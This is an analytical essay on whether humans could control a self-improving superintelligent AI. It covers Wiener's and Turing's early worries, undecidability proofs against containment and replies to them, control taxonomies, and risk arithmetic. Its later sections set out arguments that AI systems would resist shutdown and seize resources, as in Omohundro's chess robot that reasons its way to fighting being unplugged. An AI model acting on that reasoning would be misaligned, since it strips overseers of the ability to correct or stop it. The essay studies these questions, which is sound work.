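# Can humans control a self-improving AI that is more intelligent than they are, and can we know in advance?

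## What the question asks

The AI control problem is how people could keep the power to direct, correct or stop a machine more intelligent than themselves. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty published definitions of the problem and related terms, and reduces them to the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while still benefiting from a superior intelligence. The definition should include the benefit because otherwise people could solve the problem by never switching the machine on.

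Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a system that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds its makers, because he thinks a solution there would carry over to easier cases. If control failed there, people could still control many simpler systems, such as his example of a tic-tac-toe program, whose code they can check in full. The dispute is therefore about self-improving systems that are more intelligent than humans. People often confuse two questions about such a system, whether humans can control it and whether anyone can know the answer before it exists. They differ because a system might turn out to be perfectly controllable even though nobody could have shown it beforehand.

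### Turing and Wiener

The worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that thinking machines were possible. Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he thought they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He pointed to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of them. These remarks take up a few sentences at the end of the talk, which is mainly about whether machines can think. Turing did not explain how the machines would take control, or whether people could prevent it.

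Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), disputed the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. His counterexample in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a checkers program that reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, according to what had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped their makers' *complete* control. The programmer still had some control because he could switch the program off, even though he could no longer foresee its moves or beat it.

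Being able to switch a machine off helps only if the operator knows when to do it. Wiener granted that people may always come to understand what a machine is doing sooner or later, but the machine may have finished long before they do. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

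The bottle factory is fast and badly instructed, but not intelligent. Wiener had a separate worry about intelligence itself. He wrote that a slave's owner wants the slave to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supported this with the example of a Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman and quietly running the household. The example is only an analogy, and much of the later dispute is over whether it holds for a machine whose desires, if it has any, come from its designers.

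### Learning, self-improvement and self-perpetuation

The checkers program learned by changing its weights with experience, but the procedure for changing them stayed as the programmer had written it. A system that improves its own design also changes the procedure itself, then continues from the changed version.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey from the Chinese technology press, sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the system works on itself, the change lasts, and the improved system takes part in the next round. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent (a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions) speed up the training of a small chatbot. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, the agent cut the training time in a week from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes. This doesn't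 meet the conditions, because the agent improved the chatbot's training and was itself no better at the job afterwards. A model that gets a better answer by spending longer on one problem doesn't meet them either, because it is unchanged when it starts the next problem. Agents such as AIDE² come closer. They leave the model itself unchanged but rewrite the software around it (its tools, memory and working procedures) and keep the changes that work. AIDE² ran for eight days on its own and found seven improvements.

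Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, compares it to a parent making a child who then makes a grandchild. He adds that somebody has to decide what counts as "better", and that if people leave this decision to each new generation too, the descendants could soon look quite unlike their ancestors. An intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good coined in 1965, is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round. Recursive self-improvement doesn't have to speed up, since each round could bring a smaller gain than the last.

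As of early December 2026, no publicly known AI system goes through this cycle without human involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June, "We are not there yet". On 3 December, Michael Sellitto, the company's Asia-Pacific policy head, said models trained entirely by models could arrive "maybe as early as next year" if nobody intervenes, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

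A system that perpetuates itself keeps itself running or arranges its own replacement. It need not be intelligent. A computer worm, for example, copies itself from one machine to the next, so switching off any one machine does not end it. The Morris worm of 1988 disrupted thousands of computers with fixed code that did not learn or improve itself. Conversely, an agent could redesign itself every night and still stop for good when its operator closed the program.

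When a model trains a successor and then goes out of service, it is unclear what "self-improvement" means, because the improved model is not the one that did the training. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. This matters for control because people who have tested and corrected one version still need some reason to think that the results carry over to the next.

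### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The checkers program does not qualify because it exceeded its programmer in only one task, and neither would a system that beat everyone at mathematics but could not run a shop. Superintelligence and self-improvement can also occur separately. A self-improving system might stop improving well below the human level, and people might build a superintelligence themselves, one model after another. The dispute is about systems that are both self-improving and superintelligent.

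"Greatly" doesn't specify how large the gap in intelligence is, and the answer may well depend on its size. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seem to think it does. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises, they proposed limits on how far such systems may exceed human capabilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each threshold. That proposal makes sense only if a system slightly ahead of people is easier to control than one far ahead.

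The definition of superintelligence alone does not establish that such a system would escape human control. Zittrain remarks that a superintelligence would "by definition" be in a position to outfox people, then gives the sceptics' reply that when a problem exists by definition, the premises may already contain the conclusion. The sceptics have a point. Persuading a guard and finding a hole in security software are both intellectual tasks, so a superintelligence would by definition be very good at them. But whether there is a guard to persuade, and whether the system pursues anything that escape would serve, depends on the particular system and its surroundings.

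### Control, alignment and containment

Control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct or stop a system. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Containment means limiting what a system can do to the world, whatever it pursues.

Yampolskiy makes a similar division under other names. He classes restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires (alarms that go off when the system does something suspicious) as "capability control", and the attempt to build a system with no desire to cause harm as "motivational control". He says most researchers regard capability control as a temporary measure at best. The categories overlap, since a shut-off mechanism both limits a system and lets people stop it.

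Alignment, control and containment are still distinct in ways that affect the answer. A system that does exactly what its owners want, year after year, is aligned, but it is out of their control if it has become so entangled in their affairs that they could not stop it. A system that pursues something its owners never intended but halts whenever they tell it to is misaligned but under control, at least for as long as the halting works. A program on a sealed, unconnected computer is contained, though its owners may have no idea how to make it do what they want. Altman and Brockman's essay argues that even a system designed to follow human instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions.

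The published definitions mix these ideas together. One definition in Yampolskiy's collection is about how systems of any intelligence can remain "strictly under human control", while another is about building an AI that "won't want to do bad things". An AI could fully meet either definition without meeting the other.

### Four kinds of control

The word "control" can mean several things. Yampolskiy distinguishes four of them using the example of a smart self-driving car on a motorway, whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

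Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of traffic, because it takes commands almost literally. Under implicit control, it still follows the command but applies some common sense, stopping at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that he is probably looking for a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives him to the gym without waiting for a command, because it judges that a workout would do him good.

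Yampolskiy states that in the delegated case the AI is in control. To see why, suppose the passenger objects and says, "No, stop here." Under explicit control the car stops immediately, and under implicit control it stops as soon as the road allows. Under delegated control the car treats the objection as only one more piece of information about the passenger's welfare, and may drive on. Under aligned control the car acts on what it takes the passenger to hope for, so it might let the new order override its first guess or dismiss the order as a passing mood. The outcome depends on the car's design, which the term "aligned" does not specify.

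So two people can agree on every prediction about a future system and still give opposite answers to the question. Imagine that both expect a benevolent superintelligence which runs the economy well and which nobody can overrule. Someone who means delegated control will say that control has succeeded, and someone who means explicit or implicit control will say that humans have lost it. By the definition of control as a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop, the second speaker is right, however pleasant the outcome. Aligned control meets that definition only if the passenger's "no" still counts. (Yampolskiy himself argues that none of the four gives people both control and safety, which is part of his case that the problem has no solution.)

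He also considers a hybrid, in which human and machine merge, but he expects the human part to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out. The example also doesn't specify who "the human" is. The passenger, the manufacturer and the police may each want the car to stop in a different place, and Yampolskiy observes that if any random user can control an AI, *you* are not controlling it.

### Four answers

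People give four main answers to this question. Some hold that no design could give humans lasting control of a self-improving superintelligence, however much time and care went into it. Others think humans would lose control in practice, because the people who build such a system will lack the time, knowledge or restraint to keep it. A third group thinks control is achievable, either by designing it in from the start or by maintaining it as systems grow more capable. A fourth group holds that nobody can know in advance, because humans have never dealt with an intelligence superior to their own.

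These answers are closer than they sound, partly because "impossible" has more than one meaning. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, distinguishes between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". Only the proof would support the claim that control is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky has said that with 200 years to work and no penalty for failure, he would feel relaxed about humanity eventually solving the problem. He has also said that the likelier outcome is that the problem is solvable but nobody solves it in time. His position fits "achievable" if the question is whether the problem can be solved, and "lost in practice" if the question is whether people will solve it in time.

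Unlike the other three answers, the claim that nobody can know is about the evidence, not the machine. Someone who makes it can accept that one of those three is true and deny only that anyone is yet justified in choosing it. The strength of that denial depends on what "know" requires. Hardly anyone claims to have proved that a future superintelligence will stay under control, but engineers routinely trust a new bridge without proof, because they have tested the materials and seen many similar bridges stand.

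## The view that control is impossible in principle

The best-known attempt to prove that humans could not control a superintelligence comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer can solve at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program could reliably tell a superintelligence's harmful actions from its harmless ones. They define "containment" narrowly, as a strategy that blocks the machine's actions whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and allows them otherwise. Blocking every action would therefore not count as containment, even though it would keep people safe.

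### The halting problem

The proof relies on a 1936 result by Turing. Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program that counts to ten stops, but one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

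To see why, suppose that somebody has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

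### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program R that takes in D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. They then imagine two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it otherwise. Control therefore depends on Harm, which must return its answer without letting R act on the world, because otherwise the check itself could harm humans.

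The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm(T, I). It runs some program T on an input I and then, if T ever finishes, runs a routine called HarmHumans(). T computes in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and otherwise never does. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
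2. Then it also gives the right answer for HaltHarm, whatever T and I are.
3. That answer is TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
4. So Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. No such function exists.

HaltHarm is an artificial program, but the difficulty also arises with programs that are easy to describe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who could certify the program as safe could also prove the conjecture.

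So far the proof is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and that its possible inputs include all the inputs such a machine could take. The second is that at least one operation available to it harms humans. Predicting what the superintelligence will do would then include predicting what every program will do, so containment in their sense would be impossible. The second assumption is easy to accept for any system that can act in the world, but the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program is more doubtful.

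### Rice's theorem and recognising a superintelligence

The trick in HaltHarm works for many properties besides harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem is about what a program does, so it doesn't rule out checking how the code is written. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can check whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states.

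Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to superintelligence. Some programs display superintelligence and others don't, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it does. They conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

I doubt that Rice's theorem gives much reason to worry here. It also implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it plays good checkers, yet the programmer in Wiener's example noticed when his program began to beat him. People recognise an ability by watching a system use it, which can confirm that the ability is present but can't prove that it is absent. If a system hid its abilities, they would be harder to recognise, but that problem would arise even if the theorem were false.

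### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Weeks after the paper appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accepted the mathematics but disputed what follows from it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about a particular one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, and researchers have even proved that an operating system correctly implements its design.

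CSER also rejected the assumption that the AI can run any program. Engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program step by step, as Turing remarked, but nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The researchers conceded that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

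CSER is right about the logic. The theorem leaves open whether a superintelligence with specific code can be proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues partly answered this in the original paper by pointing out that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. That may well be true, but it is an engineering judgement that they don't prove.

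Their own example, the busy beaver, supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that halts after leaving as many marks on its tape as any halting machine of its size can. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver. When they wrote, the record holder among five-state machines, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, dated from 1989. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. So people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this proof came 35 years after the record was set, and a superintelligence would be much larger than a five-state machine.

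The paper's title is also stronger than its text. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people tackle other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best case for containment is therefore "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They note that billions of programs already run without proof of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people are confident that it won't. They say it is "not obvious" that the same practical safety would extend to superintelligence. This claim is much weaker than saying that superintelligence cannot be contained, and I think it's the one their argument supports.

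Conceding that the failure rate could be arbitrarily small is generous, since it would allow any degree of safety short of perfection. The theorem does not show that anyone could reach such a low rate, or what doing so would require. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that an impossibility remains even when the checker may tolerate a small error, so some researchers would reject the concession.

### Agents that run code

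The assumption that a superintelligence could run any program has become easier to accept since 2021, because commercial AI agents now write and run code, often with no one watching. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) trace the undecidability to this ability. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but when connected to a general computer it can in principle run any program, so the halting problem applies. Franco and Gershenson's proof adapts HaltHarm to agents, using a "relay" agent that runs one program and, if that program stops, runs a dangerous one. They also show that every method of labelling agents safe or unsafe gets at least one agent wrong.

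Real computers have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson find that safety becomes decidable under these limits but is PSPACE-complete, so no known method for checking it stays fast as the problem grows. A checker would always give an answer eventually, but the answer might come too late to be useful.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that ordinary programs rarely produce such hard cases but programs written to defeat a checker do. CSER similarly wrote that a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort to write. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence that writes its own code, because it could make that effort if it were trying to get past a checker.

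A gatekeeper can, however, refuse every program it can't clear, which would stop both HaltHarm and the Goldbach program. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable rulebook of a given length leaves out some harmless program of about the same length, so this gatekeeper will always refuse some harmless programs. But he also shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, provided it doesn't have to give a verdict on the programs in between. The 2021 impossibility proof depends on requiring a verdict on every program.

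### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They therefore propose that engineers start with a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, instead of building arbitrary AIs and trying to align them afterwards. Every system built this way would have the property too.

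Melo and colleagues mainly require that the system always halt. An ordinary neural network does, since it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input has L bits, engineers could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and use a "judge" function to check whether each output is acceptable. This is infeasible in practice, because even an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possibilities, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. They prefer a filter that runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a harmless dummy.

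The guarantee fails when the network runs in a loop, as it does inside an agent, because the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore force it to end, for example with a step counter. They would also limit the system to around 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They acknowledge that a decidable problem may still take too long to solve, and that a machine that always halts is not necessarily aligned. The filter would also need a function that recognises every unacceptable output of a superintelligence, and writing that function seems to me to be most of the original problem.

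Gumbau Mezquita replies to them directly. He grants that people can, at least in principle, certify one fixed, finite system. But he objects that a self-improving system keeps changing, so the guarantee would have to cover whatever configuration comes next, and no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds in all finite configurations. He also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modification leaves a system's safety status unchanged. He concludes that a system can be permanently certified as safe only if it has stopped changing its behaviour.

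This conclusion is too strong. His theorem covers only methods of self-modification that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to a method designed never to do that. His example doesn't support the conclusion either. In it, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except one. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can easily predict that the next one won't be. For other modifications, predicting whether the next version is safe would be much harder, and for some the question is undecidable. But the theorem does not settle whether people could build a system that makes only changes it can prove to be safe.

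Alfonseca and colleagues warn that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related theorem, that a deterministic system which is both accurate and trusted cannot match human reasoning about whether a specific program halts on a specific input. Under the paper's definitions, humans can prove some cases that the trusted system cannot. A trusted checker could still be very useful despite these gaps.

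Other recent results have much the same form. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) finds that certifying an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For simple feedforward networks it is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews many such theorems and grants that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he says that anyone who wants a general guarantee should consider the worst case. I agree, so the case against control depends heavily on whether control requires such a guarantee.

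### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible in principle, and his case does not depend on the halting problem. In a *Nautilus* essay, he and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that to control a superintelligence, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They think people will fall short on all three. Neither people nor today's AI systems can explain the systems' decisions. To predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, people would need to be about as intelligent as it is (others use this point to argue that nobody can know whether control will last). Even for mathematical proofs and ordinary software, verification gives only probabilistic confidence, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

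These limits are real, but they are matters of degree. Today's systems are black boxes, though later ones may not be. An operator can also control a program without being able to predict it, as with Wiener's checkers program, provided that the operator understands enough to know when to step in. So control requires some explanation, some prediction and some verification. The essay gives good reasons to think that people will have less of each than they would like, but it doesn't show that they will have too little for control.

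In his 2022 paper Yampolskiy also tries to prove directly that people cannot have both complete control and complete safety. He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control, in which the system takes commands almost literally. If someone gives the system the order "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. This does show that no system can follow every possible order. But soldiers could not follow that order either, and armies still control their soldiers. A system that answered with an error message and waited for the next command would still be under control in the sense that matters, because people could still direct, correct or stop it.

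Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, in which the system decides for itself what is good for people, by considering Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He argues that the values of this improved humanity would be so foreign to present humanity that acting on them would amount to replacing us. Even if he is wrong about this, delegated control would not be human control. The remaining types of control are intermediate, and he describes them as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. He then allows that a system that balances safety and control could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the paper that, where existential risks are concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

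Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from other fields. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, showed that a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Yampolskiy quotes him comparing this law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out things such as perpetual motion. A related theorem of Ashby's is that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate it. If he is right, a controllable superintelligence, like a perpetual-motion machine, cannot be built.

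I don't think the comparison with perpetual motion holds. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, so a patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine without looking at the drawings. There is no such law against controllable AI. The undecidability theorems don't rule out proofs that individual designs are safe, and Ashby's theorem is about ideal regulators. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby points out that a regulator which responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to respond to. A simple thermostat is a regulator of this kind, and it keeps people comfortable even though it never holds a room at exactly the right temperature.

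### Does "no guarantee" mean "no control"?

The argument from undecidability to uncontrollability has two gaps. First, even if no procedure can certify every possible system, people may still be able to guarantee the safety of the particular superintelligence they build, for the reason CSER gave. Second, even without such a guarantee, they may still be able to control it, just as they control aircraft and power stations without any guarantee that these will never fail. Undecidability limits only what people can know in advance. The Goldbach program, for example, may well be harmless even though nobody can certify it.

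Yampolskiy closes the gap between "no guarantee" and "no control" with his premise that partial safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. This is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and mathematics can't supply it. Taken literally, it would put a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe on a level with a one-in-two chance. I doubt that Yampolskiy would accept this, since he and Hunt write that safer AI is better than unfettered AI. (Who ought to have to prove what is a separate matter.)

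A better reason to worry about small risks is that they add up. Großmann argues that even a very low failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and the uses are independent, a million uses give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Hunt and Yampolskiy make a similar point about time, writing that people must consider the risk from AI for every decade of humanity's future, which is a far higher standard than keeping AI safe for a decade or two.

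### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose humans have a fixed chance *p* each year of permanently losing control, and each year is independent of the others. The chance that they are still in control after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Below, "survival" means the survival of human control, which may differ from the survival of humanity.

| Yearly chance of permanent failure | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years |
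|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A yearly risk of 1% sounds tolerable to many people, but it leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. A 99% chance would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%. Over a long enough period, the chance of survival approaches zero for any constant risk above zero. This is as close as I can get to a sound version of the claim that partial safety is insufficient.

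The conclusion depends heavily on the yearly risk being constant. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth of its value every year, as people learn how to manage these systems. The yearly risks then add up to only 10% over all of future time, and the chance of never losing control is about 90%. In general, the chance of keeping control forever is above zero if the sum of the yearly risks is finite and no single year is certain to end in failure. If the risks fall too slowly, the sum grows without limit and the chance of keeping control eventually goes to zero. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, although the chance of keeping control for a million years would still be about 87%.

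So permanent control does not require zero risk in any particular year. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky similarly writes that a proof of impossibility would have to show, among other things, that an AI cannot keep its goals stable with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. None of the theorems above shows this. Pérez-Acle states that his results give no probability of harm, and the other undecidability theorems don't give one either. The 1% in the table is only an illustration.

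The risk could also rise, for example if each new generation of systems were harder to oversee than the last, and then the table would be too optimistic. The table also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others. Suppose instead that a superintelligence is either sound, with no yearly risk, or flawed, with a yearly risk of 2%, and that people think the two equally likely. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the top row of the table, but the chance of surviving a century is about 57% instead of 37%. Much of the risk then depends on whether the design is sound. People might be able to investigate that beforehand, and each year without failure is some evidence that it is.

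The ability to repair failures matters as much as a falling risk does. The table counts only permanent failures. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year but people can repair 99 out of every 100 failures, the yearly risk of permanent failure is 0.01%, and the chance of surviving a century goes back up to 99%. If they can repair only nine out of ten, it is about 90%. Engineers keep most technologies safe this way, by expecting some failures and fixing them. But a superintelligence that escaped control might not leave anyone the opportunity to repair the failure.

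## The view that control is possible but would be lost

The view that humans would lose control of a superintelligence in practice doesn't depend on a proof that control is impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "extinction doctrine". Its core claim is that people are not on track to have methods for controlling a superintelligence by the time they build one. The rival "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever builds the first superintelligence will be able to control it and will use it to dominate everyone else. The two camps largely agree on how powerful such a system would be and how soon it could arrive, but differ mainly over whether its owners would keep control.

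### Good's proviso

I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

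Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat observes that people who quote the passage almost always leave this out. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. Barrat interprets Good as believing that only better thinking could save people from problems such as the nuclear arms race.

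Good's condition seems partly circular. He expected the machine to explain how to control it, but people could take the explanation on trust only if the machine was already honest with them. They might be able to check it instead, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never have designed a lock can still test it by trying to pick it. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed building automated AI researchers to work on alignment while keeping humans involved, which is similar to Good's idea. This could work if people can check the results, but checking gets harder as the research goes further beyond what they understand.

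Good later became much more pessimistic. In a short 1998 autobiography, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the first sentence of his paper. He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. His claim is about how people behave, since even a workable method of control is useless if nobody waits for it. Good's forecasts deserve some caution, though, because in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

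### The modern argument

The best-known recent version of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A review in Lawfare quotes them as predicting that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves open that people with much better techniques could build one safely.

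Together with older work by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, their case has four premises:

1. Training shapes what a system does without writing its goals directly, so the system may end up with goals that its makers did not intend (Yudkowsky and Soares).
2. Capable agents with very different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources (Omohundro, Bostrom).
3. A system with unintended goals may behave well for as long as it is weak (Bostrom).
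4. Once a system can resist correction, the first serious failure may be the last, because nobody will be able to repair it (Yudkowsky and Soares).

If all four are true, people who rely on present methods could lose control with little or no warning.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up a structure containing billions of numbers, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts them until the system's outputs score well. Nobody writes a goal into the system; the procedure rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

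Omohundro illustrates the problem with a chess-playing robot that has a register counting the games it has won. A robot whose goal is to win games and one whose goal is to make that count as high as possible will both play good chess, but they will behave differently once the second finds that it can increase the count without playing. Omohundro proposes defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This works if designers write the goal themselves, which they can't do with a trained system.

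This premise establishes only that the goals *may* be wrong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks they have mostly turned out well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He finds it a close choice between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, and says he would probably pick Claude. But he remains very worried about future systems. His worry depends on whether the good results will carry over to them, which the first premise does not settle.

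### Reasons to stay switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk in Memphis, he claimed that even a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Suppose also that resisting would take up time in which it could have won ten games. Resisting would then lead to more wins on average if it raised the robot's chance of staying on by more than one percentage point. The robot has this reason to resist even if it does not fear death, because it cannot win games while it is off. More hardware would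 also let it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire hardware, even hardware that belongs to someone else.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate goals. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, because most people have good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do it. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. An agent that had to make 32 paperclips, and always chose the action most likely to succeed, could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, because each check would add a little certainty. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or a better option came up.

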